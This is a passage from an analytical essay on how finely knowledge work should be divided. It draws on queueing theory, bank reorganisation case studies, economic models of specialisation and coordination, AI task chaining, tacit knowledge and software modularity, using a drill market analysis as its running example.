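where λ is the arrival rate, *S* is the length of a task, and ρ is the share of time the worker is busy. Because the formula uses the average of the squared length, a few very long tasks count heavily. With Loch's mixture of tasks, *W* comes to about 22 hours. If every task took exactly 1.2 hours, it would be 0.75 × 1.44 / 0.2 = 5.4 hours, although the worker would be just as busy. After that a job would never wait again, because jobs would leave the first worker at least 1.2 hours apart, which is all the time the second one needs. The whole series would take 10.2 hours, and four generalists in parallel would take about 9.6. So when the work is irregular, the series takes more than eight times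 as long as the parallel office, and when the work is perfectly regular it takes about 6 percent longer. Loch likewise concludes that merging brings only marginal benefits where processing is highly regular. Car plants go to great trouble to make each station's work take the same time, and de Prony's sheets of additions must have been fairly regular too.

A firm can also shorten the wait without merging anything, by letting routine tasks go first. This cuts the time in the series by more than half, because fewer jobs get stuck behind a slow one, and it requires neither training nor software. Loch criticises Hammer and Champy for ignoring this option. Combining the rule with parallel work appears to do better still, but the figure of 5.2 hours is hard to believe, because it leaves less than half an hour of waiting per job in an office where all four workers would be busy when most jobs arrived.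 The other four results are enough to support the argument.

These results hold even without misunderstandings at handoffs or time spent reading files. Loch's generalists are exactly as fast as the specialists, and every arrangement uses the same 4.8 hours of labour per job. A fall from seven days to four hours could therefore come entirely from shorter queues. That would matter a great deal to a customer waiting for credit, but it wouldn't show that splitting the work had wasted effort or made the decisions worse. The copies in Ought's thought experiment answer at once, so queues would never form.

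Shorter queues can't explain the other claim about IBM Credit, that productivity rose a hundredfold. Loch could not account for it without heavy automation, which Hammer and Champy don't mention. MIT Sloan Management Review offers a partial explanation, reporting that IBM Credit was issuing more than ten times as many quotes as in 1985 and using a computer for more than half of them. If output rose about tenfold, a hundredfold rise in productivity would have required cutting staff by nine-tenths. Vaughan (2020) also argues in *IBM Credit Revisited* that other factors probably contributed, and that managers need to recognise them before copying the solution elsewhere.

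Loch lists several drawbacks that are missing from the success stories. Generalists can command higher wages, losing them does more damage because of their training, and IBM Credit's software may have been very expensive. A specialist who does one task all day may also be faster at it, as Smith thought. Volvo and other carmakers repeatedly gave assembly workers broader jobs, and Loch describes these experiments as consistent failures.

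### One technology on two floors of a bank

A large American bank provides a better test than either company, because two departments under the same vice-president received the same new technology, with opposite results. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) describe the bank in *Upstairs, Downstairs* under the pseudonym Cabot Bank. They interviewed staff and managers over 15 months and watched each department at work for about ten hours. In 1994 the bank introduced cheque imaging, which photographs each cheque so that any authorised employee can view it on a screen. It also bought software that reads the amounts.

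The downstairs department processed deposits, 2.8 million cheques a day by the late 1990s. Before imaging, a proof machine operator took a bundle of several hundred cheques deposited by a shop, removed the staples, turned the cheques to face the same way, keyed in the amounts, added them up and looked for the mistake if the total didn't match the deposit slip. These tasks come in a natural order and need different skills, so they look ideal for an assembly line. Autor and colleagues suspect that the bank had kept them together because carrying paper from one worker to another cost too much.

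Once the bank could send pictures of cheques instead of the cheques themselves, it divided the job. Preparers removed staples, keyers typed the amounts that the software couldn't read, and "image balancers" looked for errors. The picture contained everything a keyer needed to know. If the figures on a cheque were unclear, the first keyer passed the picture to another who worked more slowly, looking at the whole cheque and comparing the figures with the amount in words.

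Pay came to vary by task, as Babbage would have expected. In 1998 dollars, proof machine operators had earned $10.03 an hour, while preparers now earned $9.51, balancers $11.00 and the best keyers $13.50. The number of workers per million cheques fell from 67 to 53. But the drop doesn't measure the benefit of dividing the job, because by 1999 the software was reading about 57 percent of the amounts, a task that had been a large part of the operators' work.

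The upstairs department dealt with exceptions, the 3 percent or so of cheques that needed individual attention. The bank had long run this department as something close to an assembly line. One group of clerks verified signatures on large cheques, another handled customers' requests to stop a payment, a third dealt with overdrafts, and about thirty people mostly moved boxes of cheques between the groups. Clerks learned their task quickly and knew little about anyone else's, and turnover was 30 percent a year.

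This arrangement worked badly when a customer who was short of money wrote several cheques to gain time and then asked the bank to stop them. A single cheque could set off both a stop-payment exception and an overdraft exception, and, if it was large, a signature check as well. Three clerks would then search the same large box for the same cheque, and each would see only part of what was going on. The bank might mistakenly charge the customer both a stop-payment fee and an overdraft fee. If the customer complained at a branch, the branch had no single person upstairs to call.

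Managers asked the clerks what irritated them about their work and how to improve it. The clerks agreed that the department should divide the work by customer account, so that one person would handle every exception on an account. A clerk who saw a stop-payment order would then expect a false overdraft to follow. The bank gave each clerk 80 hours of training and began the change before the cameras were ready. The old department had needed 650 workers for 65,000 exceptions a day. By the end of 1995, with the jobs merged but the clerks still using paper cheques, it needed 530. A year after imaging arrived, it needed 470. Merging the jobs thus accounted for two-thirds of the 180 positions saved.

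This is much stronger evidence than the time savings at IBM Credit because it measures the number of people needed for a fixed amount of work, and because the new jobs came before the new technology. The bank's managers supplied the figures, and Autor and colleagues couldn't check them against an independent source. But the managers hadn't expected so large a gain from the new jobs alone, so they had less reason than a consultant to exaggerate it.

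Autor and colleagues attribute the difference between the floors to whether the tasks were complementary, meaning that doing one makes a worker better at another. They draw on a model by the economists Assar Lindbeck and Dennis Snower. Knowing about a stopped cheque helps a clerk deal with the overdraft, but removing staples doesn't help anyone read bad handwriting. None of the upstairs tasks was hard, and high-school graduates had done each of them after brief training. Splitting them was wasteful because they were interdependent, like the steps of the drill analysis.

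But some of the waste came from paper. When one clerk took over an account, two others no longer had to look for the same cheque. Imaging would have ended those searches even if the bank had kept the narrow jobs, so part of the saving of 120 workers came from removing work that electronic files make unnecessary anyway. Separating the two effects would require comparing merged and narrow jobs after both had imaging. Some banks introduced imaging and kept the narrow jobs, but Autor and colleagues have no productivity figures for them. The two departments also had different aims. Downstairs, the bank followed a template from its equipment supplier, while upstairs the vice-president wanted better service and more interesting jobs as well as higher output.

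Merging the jobs cut the wage bill by less than it cut the number of workers. The number of workers upstairs fell 28 percent, but their average pay rose 27 percent, from $10.64 to $13.50 an hour in 1998 dollars, partly because other banks wanted people with this training. The department's hourly wage bill therefore fell about 8 percent, from about $6,900 to $6,300. At the new wage, the 530 workers who did the work without imaging would have cost about 3 percent more than the original 650. The true saving was probably somewhat larger, because the earlier average leaves out the more senior fifth of the staff. Even so, with paper cheques the new arrangement may have saved little more than it added in wages, before counting the cost of training or the value of fewer wrong fees.

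Managers also found that they could teach clerks to use the computers but had more trouble teaching them to see how one exception affected another. The managers began asking applicants to describe problems they had solved in earlier jobs or at school, which favoured college graduates, whom the department had not recruited before.

The bank could have merged these jobs years earlier, since this required no new technology. Managers told Autor and colleagues that they hadn't done so because they had been busy absorbing the banks that Cabot had bought. The researchers suggest that the change may have become clearly worthwhile only once imaging was on the way, which fits the wage figures. If the managers' answer is right, though, a large bank in a competitive industry kept a wasteful arrangement for a long time because nobody had looked at it. This weakens the argument that some firm would already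 have found a cheaper way to organise knowledge work if there were one, because managers who overlook a saving from merging jobs could also overlook one from splitting them.

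## How finely does it pay to divide work?

Cabot Bank saved labour by splitting jobs in one department and merging them in another, so no single degree of division suits all work. Economists usually weigh the gain from narrower jobs, which make each worker more productive or cheaper, against the effort of combining the work of more people. At some point, the added effort outweighs the gain from another split.

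### Practice and coordination

Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, gave this balance its best-known form. In their model a product requires many tasks, and someone has to do every one of them. The workers start out identical. If *n* of them share the tasks equally, each has *n* times as long for any one task as a person working alone, and uses part of that time to get better at it. Output per worker therefore rises with *n*. The cost of coordination rises too. It includes misunderstandings and breakdowns in supply, but also shirking and attempts by one member to extort a larger share from the rest. Net output per worker is

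*y* = *A* · *H*^γ · *n*^θ − λ · *n*^β,

where *A* is the level of technology, *H* is general knowledge, and γ sets how much that knowledge helps. The exponent θ measures how much it pays to build up skill at a particular task. The last two parameters describe the cost of coordination, with λ setting its size and β how fast it grows.

Suppose that *A* · *H*^γ is 10, θ is ½ and β is 1, so that *y* = 10√*n* − λ*n*. Without coordination losses, making a team four times as large would double each worker's output. But each worker loses λ of output to coordination for every member of the team, so the whole team loses λ*n*², which grows about as fast as the number of pairs of people who might have to talk. Enlarging the team raises output per worker until 5/√*n* falls to λ, at *n* = 25/λ².

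With λ = 1, the best team has 25 workers, who net 25 units each, compared with 9 for someone who does everything alone. With λ = 2, each worker loses twice as much output to coordination at any given team size. The best *n* then falls to a quarter of its former value, 6.25, and each worker nets 12.5 units. A firm that kept its 25 workers would net nothing. TheIZE of this reduction depends on the exponents. If the output each worker loses to coordination grew with the square of *n*, doubling λ would reduce the best *n* by only about 37 percent.

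The curve is flat near the best point. With λ = 1, teams of 16 and of 36 both net 24 units per worker, only 4 percent below the maximum. A firm could therefore divide its work much too finely or much too coarsely and hardly notice. This limits what anyone can infer from how firms organise themselves, because competition should weed out very costly arrangements but does little to sort among fairly good ones.

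Becker and Murphy illustrate the balance with paediatricians, most of whom don't specialise in a single childhood disease. A doctor who saw only ear infections would learn more about them, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several doctors. Specialists do exist for liver disease and cancer, where the extra knowledge is worth the trouble. Historians could each study only a few years, but those years are connected to the ones before and after, so they choose longer, more self-contained periods.

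In the model, more general knowledge raises the return to specialising, so knowledge work can still become more divided. Becker and Murphy point out that at most 15 percent of doctors in the nineteenth century were specialists, compared with over 75 percent of American doctors by the time they wrote. But these doctors, like the historians, divide their work into fields with relatively few connections between them. A liver specialist still examines the patient, interprets the tests and chooses the treatment. The formula can't show where to divide the work, because it assumes that every task depends on the others to the same degree.

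The main weakness of Becker and Murphy's account is that it doesn't measure coordination costs. They ask why the pin factories in Smith's England didn't combine and divide the work further, and answer that the costs of combining must have outweighed the gains. But they admit that each factory may have served a separate local market. Unless coordination costs are measured, almost any amount of division can look like the best one.

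### The cost of designing a line

The coordination costs Becker and Murphy describe recur with everything the team produces. An assembly line also takes time to set up, because somebody has to work out the steps, write the instructions and train the staff before the first case. If setup takes *F* hours and the line then saves *s* hours on each case, the firm recovers that time after *F*/*s* cases.

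Suppose an assembly line for market analyses takes 300 hours to design and cuts each analysis from 40 hours to 30. After 30 analyses, the line has saved as much time as it took to design. A toolmaker that studies the Polish drill market once a decade would take 300 years to reach that point. One that does five similar studies a year would take six years, and by then new retailers or new kinds of drill might have made the instructions obsolete.

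The calculation should use money, since a line can also save by using cheaper labour, as Babbage explained. If each analysis still took 40 hours but the firm paid $30 an hour instead of $60, the line would save $1,200 per analysis. Designing the line would cost $18,000 at the higher wage, so the firm would recover that cost after 15 analyses.

For a single analysis, an assembly line pays only if designing it costs less than it saves on that one case, and it can't save more than the whole cost of the case. This is almost impossible when the question is unfamiliar. Before writing instructions for whoever estimates the market's size, the designer has to know which drills compete with the company's own and whether discount chains matter. Finding that out is a large part of the analysis. By the time the instructions are good enough for a stranger to follow, the designer could probably have written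 the report. An AI system might write instructions much faster than a person, but it would first need the same understanding of the case.

This argument revives Smith's view that the size of the market limits the division of labour. Becker and Murphy play down that limit, noting that any large city has many specialists with the same skills, whereas a shortage of customers would leave room for only one of each. But an assembly line needs many cases that go through the same steps, and a city may lack those even if it has enough work to keep many consultants busy.

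However, low volume can't be the whole explanation. Cabot Bank had enough exceptions to justify almost any way of dividing the work, and merging the jobs still saved labour.

### When one step helps with another

*Multi-Task Learning and the Reorganization of Work* (Lindbeck and Snower, 1999) explains how combining steps into one job can work better than dividing them, whatever the volume of work. In its model, workers get better at a step partly by practising it, which favours narrow jobs. They also improve by using what they learn from other steps, which favours broad jobs. For example, someone who sells a product learns what customers want and uses this when repairing it or advising on its design.

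A simplified version of their model has two workers and two steps, and a product needs equal amounts of both. An hour's work on a step yields

1 + *p*τ + *c*(1 − τ),

where τ is the share of time the worker spends on that step, *p* is the benefit of practice and *c* is the benefit of knowing the other step. Two specialists each produce 1 + *p*. Two generalists who split their time evenly have half the practice at each step but also know the other one, and together they produce 1 + (*p* + *c*)/2 of each. The generalists do better whenever *c* is larger than *p*. With *p* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.5, for example, they produce 1.4 and the specialists 1.3.

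This result doesn't depend on how hard the steps are or how smoothly handoffs go. The specialists could pass their work along perfectly and still produce less, because neither has learned what the other step would have taught them. For the drill analysis, *c* is probably large, because someone who has spent an hour with competitors' prices already has a good idea of which shops to ask about.

Some dependencies between steps give people less reason to merge them. Secretaries make managers more productive, but as Lindbeck and Snower observe, managers don't have to do the typing themselves to benefit. For the drill analysis, it matters most whether knowledge gained in one step improves another and is hard to pass on in words.

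Lindbeck and Snower argue that firms in rich countries were merging jobs in the 1990s because of cheaper information, more flexible machines, better-educated workers and a growing dislike of monotonous work. But they note in a footnote that specialisation was increasing in much of research, medicine and law. These are central kinds of knowledge work, so the theory doesn't support a general claim that such work is becoming less divided. The two trends could both be true, since people can cover a narrower field, as the liver specialist does, while still doing every step within it.

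The same kind of learning affects automation. In *Workflows and Automation* (2026), Trammell models groups of tasks where doing one makes a worker more productive at the others. Automating the first few tasks in such a group adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the tasks that aren't automated. Automating the rest adds more, because workers then no longer need the practice.

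### Scripts and surprises

An assembly line coordinates its workers by fixing each person's task in advance. The person fitting the lock doesn't have to ask where the holes are, because the design specifies their position. This works as long as nobody learns anything that ought to change the plan. *Adaptive Organizations* (Dessein and Santos, 2006) builds its theory on this point.

In their model, every step has circumstances that only the worker doing it can observe. The worker can adjust the step to fit them, but then the other steps have to fit the adjustment. A worker who also does those other steps will make them fit. Colleagues will do so only if they get the message and understand it, which happens with probability *p*. When they may not, it can be better to stick to the plan and ignore some of what one has learned. The share of a surprise that a worker should act on is

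*a* / (*a* + *b*(*n* − *t*)(1 − *p*)),

where *a* is the importance of fitting local circumstances, *b* is the importance of fitting the other steps, *n* is the number of steps and *t* is how many of them one worker does. With six steps, *a* and *b* both equal to 1, and messages that get through half the time, the shares are as follows.

| Steps per worker | Share of a surprise the worker acts on |
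|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 6 | 100% |

Suppose the person collecting drill prices discovers that Polish discount chains sell good drills under their own brands. This should change the list of competitors, the estimate of the market's size and the choice of shops to approach. Someone handling the whole case can rethink the entire analysis, but on an assembly line where messages between workers are unreliable, the price collector's best response is mostly to fill in the price table as instructed.

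Most of the gain from broadening a job comes at the end, when one person does all six steps. Going from one step to three barely helps, because the worker still has to worry about the half of the analysis that others do. Dessein and Santos conclude that organisations tend to have either narrow jobs, fixed plans and little communication, or broad jobs and a lot of discretion and communication. A firm that broadens its jobs only slightly may therefore see no benefit and wrongly decide that broad jobs don't work.

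Broad jobs are better than single-step jobs when the surprises are large enough. With the numbers above, specialists lose 0.71 times the variance of the circumstances at each step because their response is limited, while whole-case workers lose nothing. If broad jobs add 0.5 to the labour cost of each step, they are cheaper overall only when the variance exceeds 0.7.

Dessein and Santos show that a higher coordination cost can lead a firm to divide work more finely, whereas in Becker and Murphy's model it always means less division. If the steps are so interdependent that coordination is very hard, the firm can forbid workers to adjust them. Everyone then follows the script and the steps fit together, and the only loss is that none of them suits local circumstances. The loss from narrow jobs never exceeds this, however interdependent the steps are, so the firm should keep narrow jobs if they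 save more than that. A car plant combines extreme specialisation with extreme interdependence in this way.

Interdependence alone doesn't explain why firms leave an analysis undivided. The explanation also has to include their need to adjust the work to what they find along the way. A firm could use a rigid template to divide its drill analysis into parts that fit together, but the result might not match the real market.

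Better communication can also lead to broader jobs. When messages rarely get through, a firm may stick to a script and narrow jobs. When communication is somewhat better, it becomes worth letting people adjust their work. Those adjustments have to be coordinated, and one way to do that is to give each person more steps. In a worked example with 12 tasks, Dessein and Santos find that jobs first get broader as communication improves and narrow again only when it is nearly perfect. If AI tools make it easier to brief a colleague, firms won't necessarily divide their work more finely.

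Dessein and Santos take an example from Hammer and Champy's account of product design at Kodak. Several groups designed the parts of a camera at the same time from one basic plan. Each group made changes, often improvements, without telling the others, so the parts didn't fit and the design had to start again. Statistical support for the theory is weaker. In the clearest test they cite, a comparison of Japanese and American workplaces, there was more specialisation where tasks were more interdependent, but the result was significant only at the 10 percent level.

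### Wages and handoffs

None of these models is about an ordered sequence, where it matters which steps sit next to each other. The model of Demirer and colleagues is, and it gives a formula for the trade-off between wages and handoffs described earlier. A job is a run of neighbouring steps, and the firm pays the worker for all the skills in it, for every hour worked, including hours when most of those skills sit idle. The cost of one job is therefore

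(sum of its skills) × (time for its steps + time for the handoff at its end).

In their example, three steps need skill levels of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 hours. A handoff after the first step takes 3 hours because the next worker needs a long explanation. A handoff after the second takes half an hour. There are four ways to divide the work.

| Jobs | Cost if handoffs were free | Cost with handoffs |
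|---|---|---|
| Three workers, one step each | 9 | 18.5 |
| Steps 1 and 2 together, step 3 separate | 16 | 18 |
| Step 1 separate, steps 2 and 3 together | 15 | 24 |
| One worker for everything | 30 | 30 |

If handoffs were free, the firm would divide the work completely. Because they have a cost, it does best to keep the first two steps together in one job, which costs 4 × 3.5 = 14, while the other job costs 2 × 2 = 4. Where the firm divides the work matters as much as how often. Splitting it in two places costs only slightly more than the best single split, but a single split in the wrong place costs a third more than the best one. Handoffs cost least at points where one person can briefly describe the work to another, such as a finished design or a signed-off specification.

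Handing off a task takes time, which is why a firm pays an analyst's wage for formatting tables. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a professor who wipes the board during a lecture. A cleaner would do it for less, but the professor would have to find one and explain what to wipe while the students waited.

Even so, the whole-case worker is by far the most expensive option in the table. One worker would be the cheapest choice only if the first handoff took more than 5 hours, which is as long as all the work takes. This result depends heavily on how wages rise as a job gets broader. Demirer and colleagues assume that the skills for different steps don't overlap, so the firm pays for their sum. They note that skills overlap in practice, and for their broader argument they assume only that each additional step requires some additional skill.

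In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) assumes instead that a job's wage depends on its most expert task. Under that rule, with the same times, one worker would cost 3 × 5 = 15. The best division would cost 14.5, and it still keeps the first two steps together. If the second handoff took an hour rather than half an hour, having one worker do the whole case would be cheapest. Gans's rule seems to fit the drill analysis better, because an analyst who can estimate demand can usually also collect prices and format tables without extra training. A hospital that wanted one person to be both surgeon and anaesthetist would come closer to paying for the sum of the two skills.

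### When AI does several steps in a row

In the model of Demirer and colleagues, a person has to check any step that AI does alone. In what they call a chain, AI does several steps in a row and the person checks only the last output. This saves time, but the AI has to start the chain again if that output is wrong. The expected human time for a chain is the time for one check divided by the probability that every step succeeds.

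In one of their examples, read here in minutes, the three steps have these values.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check AI's work | Chance that AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

Taken separately, the first step is slightly faster by hand (25 minutes against 25/0.95 ≈ 26.3 with AI), and so is the second (6 against 3.5/0.3 ≈ 11.7). Only the third is worth giving to AI, at 4/0.9 ≈ 4.4 minutes, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three steps as a chain, it succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90 ≈ 0.26, so a person has to check about four attempts. Each check takes only 4 minutes, so the total falls to 15.6 minutes. Letting AI do the second step saves time even though it fails there seven times in ten, because giving that step to a person would break the chain.

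The saving comes from assuming that the person always notices when the first step was wrong, without ever spending 25 minutes on its output. That might be roughly true for a computer program with good tests, but in the drill analysis, a well-written final report could easily hide the fact that the first step left out the discount chains. If checking the final output properly took more than about 9 minutes instead of 4, the chain would take longer than treating the steps separately. If it meant checking all three steps on every attempt, the chain would take over two hours. Demirer and colleagues mention that longer chains might take longer to check, and argue that chaining can still save time as long as the extra checking takes less time than doing the added step separately.

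The order of the steps also matters. In another example, two steps suit AI fairly well and two suit it badly. When the two kinds alternate, people do everything by hand, which takes 28 minutes. If the same steps are reordered so that the two that suit AI are adjacent, AI does both in a chain and the total falls to about 24 minutes.

Demirer and colleagues test whether AI use follows this pattern using O*NET, a US database that lists about 18,000 tasks for more than 850 occupations. They treat each task as a step. To identify the steps AI carries out, they use the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches millions of conversations with the chatbot Claude to O*NET tasks. O*NET doesn't record the order of the tasks, so they have the language model GPT-5-mini put them in a plausible order. They also use a catalogue of business processes in which practitioners recorded the order of 13,482 steps.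 The catalogue has no information about AI, so they label each step's AI use based on the most similar O*NET task.

Steps that AI carries out tend to cluster. They come in runs that average 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, longer than in a thousand random rearrangements of each. A step is about 11 percentage points more likely to be done by AI if an adjacent step is too. In comparisons within groups of related occupations or among similar activities, this gap falls to between 4 and 6 points, and steps two places away make no detectable difference.

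The third prediction, that AI does less where suitable steps are scattered, has mixed support. It holds in the business processes. The occupations show no clear effect, although an earlier version of the paper reported one for jobs. Demirer and colleagues suspect that the order GPT-5-mini supplied is too rough for this test. That is plausible, but only 4 percent of the steps in the business processes count as done by AI after the matching, which weakens that evidence too.

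This evidence shows that people use AI for neighbouring steps, but not whether they check the output of one step before starting the next, because the tests don't distinguish between AI working alone and AI working with a person. Someone who asks Claude for an analysis, corrects it, and then asks for a report would produce the same pattern. Neighbouring steps may also resemble each other in ways the controls miss, and Demirer and colleagues present the results as associations, not effects. The average run is also short, at 1.45 steps. However, the usage data come from a 2025 study, and the model implies that chains lengthen as AI improves, so runs may well be longer by now.

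### Which way AI moves the boundaries

The data can't yet show how AI changes the breadth of jobs, because firms haven't had time to redraw them. In theory, AI could make jobs broader or narrower. It reduces the skill and time people need for a step, which makes it cheaper to add that step to someone's job. But less skilled workers are also paid less for the time they spend on handoffs, and AI may shorten handoffs by summarising the work so far. Both effects make it cheaper to split jobs.

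The example with three workers shows both effects. Suppose AI takes over the first step and leaves a check that still takes an hour but needs a skill of only 1. Three separate jobs now cost 10.5, while keeping the first two steps together costs 11, so jobs become narrower. Suppose instead that AI takes over the third step and leaves a 15-minute check that needs a skill of 0.2. Having one worker do everything now costs about 13.7, and the next-best arrangement costs about 14.1, so the firm stops dividing the work. The same technology can therefore make jobs narrower or broader, depending on which step it takes over.

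*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) focuses on how much it costs to take a task out of a job. If it is cheap, AI does the task by itself and the person keeps a narrower job. If it is expensive, AI helps with the task but the person keeps the whole job, which protects both the job and the worker's share of the income it generates. At Cabot Bank, reading cheque amounts was cheap to separate once the bank had pictures of the cheques, but handling exceptions was probably expensive to separate. Knowing which tasks AI can do is therefore not enough to predict what will happen to an occupation.

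Technology can change the cost of separating tasks. In Gans's model of job boundaries, a machine with standardised interfaces splits a job, while one that works well only when its user knows the context tends to widen it. AI can regroup tasks into different jobs without automating any of them, just by reducing the context lost between workers. Gans also finds that when technology changes smoothly, the savings from adjusting job boundaries are usually small compared with the change in what people do. This resembles the flat curve in the Becker–Murphy example and suggests many firms will be slow to redraw jobs even when the best boundaries have moved.

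Gans and Goldfarb show why partial automation can be valuable even if a job's boundaries stay the same. In their model, as in Kremer's, task qualities multiply, but a worker who hands one task to a machine has more time for the others. A worker who does four tasks in four hours, each at a quality of 0.8, achieves a total quality of 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. If a machine takes one task, the worker has 80 minutes for each of the other three, which might raise their quality to 0.9. The total is then higher even if the machine does its task worse than the worker did, at a quality of 0.6, since 0.9³ × 0.6 ≈ 0.44. Because the tasks interact, a firm may automate nothing for a while and then several tasks at once.

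In these models, people still do the remaining work, and several of the gains from dividing it depend on that. If every worker is a copy of the same AI model, a copy that does five steps costs no more per hour than a copy that does one. The wage in Demirer and colleagues' cost formula then no longer rises with the breadth of the job, so each split adds a handoff and saves nothing. Copies of a fixed model also don't become more skilled by repeating a step, which removes the benefit of practice in Becker and Murphy's model. A developer could recover some of the savings by giving easy steps to a smaller, cheaper model, much as Babbage's manufacturer gave them to a boy, or by training separate models for separate steps. Otherwise, dividing AI work has to bring other benefits, such as finishing sooner by running parts at the same time or letting people inspect each part.

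## Why can't the next worker simply pick up the file?

The models above include a number for the effort of a handoff, but not the reasons it takes effort. A worker can look at a half-built car door and see what has been done to it. A half-finished analysis contains the results so far, but usually leaves out the options its maker rejected, the doubts that remain and the purpose of the work.

Suppose the first person on the drill analysis hands over a table of competitors' prices. This person ignored two price-comparison sites because they list unofficial imports, and suspects that one retailer's figures are out of date. They also know that the board only wants to decide whether to lease a warehouse, so rough numbers will do. The table contains none of this. The next worker may go back to the rejected sites, trust the stale prices, or spend a day making the numbers more precise than the board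 needs.

Writing down everything the next worker might need can take longer than the work itself. Suppose each step takes ten minutes and involves twenty small judgements, each of which takes half a minute to record and a quarter of a minute to read. The notes for one step then take ten minutes to write and five to read. If only one judgement turns out to matter, a worker who knew which one could pass it on in under a minute, but the price collector can't know that before the later steps have turned anything up. Each worker also has to read all the earlier notes, because a fact from the first step may matter at the tenth. On a line of twelve such steps, the reading takes 5 × (12 × 11)/2 = 330 minutes and the writing another 110, for two hours of actual analysis. One analyst who remembers the case needs only the two hours. Real workers would write and read much less than this, but they would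 make more mistakes.

A critic of factored cognition makes a similar point about meetings. Someone may sit silently through most of a meeting, then speak up to say that they tried a colleague's idea last week and it failed. In factored cognition, the critic argues, each person presents a report and leaves the room, so they aren't there to notice when their knowledge becomes relevant.

### What the maker knows

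Some knowledge is hard to write down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. We can pick out a familiar face in a crowd, for example, without being able to say how. An experienced analyst may feel that a price looks wrong before finding the reason. Factory workers have tacit skills too, but the worker who fits the lock doesn't need the skill of the one who fitted the window. The next person to work on an analysis often needs the earlier worker's judgement as well as its result.

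Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, describes one group of programmers trying to take over another's work. Group A had written a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. Group B wanted to extend the language modestly and run it on a different machine. It had the annotated program, full documentation and a long written discussion of the design, and could ask group A for advice. When group B submitted its plans, group A instantly saw that several major ones made no use of facilities discussed at length in the documentation, and relied instead on patches that would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the design. Group A suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

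Group B was highly motivated and had the relevant information in writing, but it couldn't tell which parts of the documentation applied to its own problem. Naur calls the missing understanding a "theory", a term he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Programmers who have the theory of a program can explain how it relates to the world, justify why each part is the way it is, and see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thinks no set of rules could capture this last ability, just as nobody can state the criteria by which people find two faces or tunes alike.

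Testing may not reveal the problem to the next worker, either. Naur points out that programmers can often make a change in many ways that all give the correct behaviour, though only some of them fit the design. The damage from the others appears later. Other programmers eventually took over group B's compiler without group A's guidance, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it useless. In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may keep running, and people notice its death only when they ask for a change and nobody can respond intelligently.

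Naur's evidence is two cases that he experienced himself or heard about from people involved, and his claim about rules goes well beyond it. Group B did get a working compiler in the end. His second case also shows that several people can hold the same theory. A group that installed and repaired an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines of code had worked on it full time for years, starting while it was still being designed. Its members easily solved problems that others could not solve with the documentation. This supports small, stable teams as much as workers who handle a whole case. It is mainly evidence against using interchangeable workers who see a case for ten minutes.

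Copies of one person would avoid part of this problem. Every Hugh in Christiano's tree has the same habits and skills, so no Hugh has to teach another how to spot a suspicious price. But a fresh copy doesn't know what the last one learned about this case, which is the kind of knowledge group B lacked.

### Choosing where to split

How much the next worker needs to know depends on where the firm divides the work. Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, calls information "sticky" when it is costly to acquire, transfer and use somewhere else. In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, he finds that people tend to solve a problem where the sticky information is. If that information is in several places, the work may go back and forth between them, or the firm may split the problem into parts that each need information from only one place.

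The exact position of a boundary therefore matters, von Hippel (1990) argues in *Task Partitioning*, because it determines how much solving a problem on one side depends on what people do on the other. He thinks managers can predict this in many projects, then move the boundary or make it easier for people to work together across it. The toolmaker could easily send out its finished report for translation, but separating the choice of competitors from the estimate of the market's size would likely cause problems.

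Physical production has a similar problem. In an earlier draft (1988) of his paper, von Hippel notes that closely integrating steel-making with rolling lowers costs because the steel needs less reheating. An analyst who takes over a case must also restore what was lost in the handoff, which is an understanding of the case. Analysts may not realise how much they have failed to understand, whereas the heat lost from steel can be measured with a thermometer.

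In "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, described systems that divide well, which he called nearly decomposable. His example was a building whose rooms have thick walls, with thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Heat spreads quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. To predict a cubicle's temperature over the next few minutes, one can ignore the other rooms, and over the next few days one needs only their average temperatures. If a problem has this structure, the people working on one part need only a short summary of the others.

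Simon also told a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches had about a thousand parts each. Whenever a customer interrupted Tempus, his unfinished watch fell to pieces. Hora built stable units of ten parts and combined them into larger ones, so each interruption lost him only a little work. Simon estimated that, with a 1 percent chance of an interruption at each part, Tempus would take about four thousand times as long per watch, though the exact answer is closer to two thousand. A proved lemma resembles one of Hora's units, because a mathematician can use it without knowing how anyone found the proof. The price table is more like Tempus's half-built watch, because it loses much of its value when the person who made it leaves.

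Programmers have to create such stable units, and the natural way of dividing a program may not produce them. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways to divide a small program that makes an index. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each line of text to the end, keeping each version, then sorts all the versions alphabetically. "Wealth of Nations" also appears as "of Nations Wealth" and "Nations Wealth of", so a reader can find it under any of its words.

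The conventional design follows the order of processing, with separate modules to read the text, rotate the lines, sort them and print them. In Parnas's alternative, each module hides a design decision from the rest. One module stores the text, and the others can request a particular character from it without depending on how the text is stored. Parnas then considers five decisions that programmers might later want to change.

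| Decision that changes | Modules affected if split by processing step | Modules affected if split by decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | 1 | 1 |
| Whether to keep all the text in memory | All | 1 |
| How to pack characters in memory | All | 1 |
| Whether to store the rotated lines in full | 3 | 1 |
| Whether to sort everything at once | At least 2 | 1 |

Parnas concludes that it is almost always wrong to start dividing a program from a flowchart of its steps, which is how an assembly line is divided. For the drill analysis, his approach would give one person everything that depends on the choice of retailers, from prices to market size, and perhaps give another the import rules and safety certificates. Like the liver specialist, each person would still have a substantial problem to solve rather than a ten-minute step.

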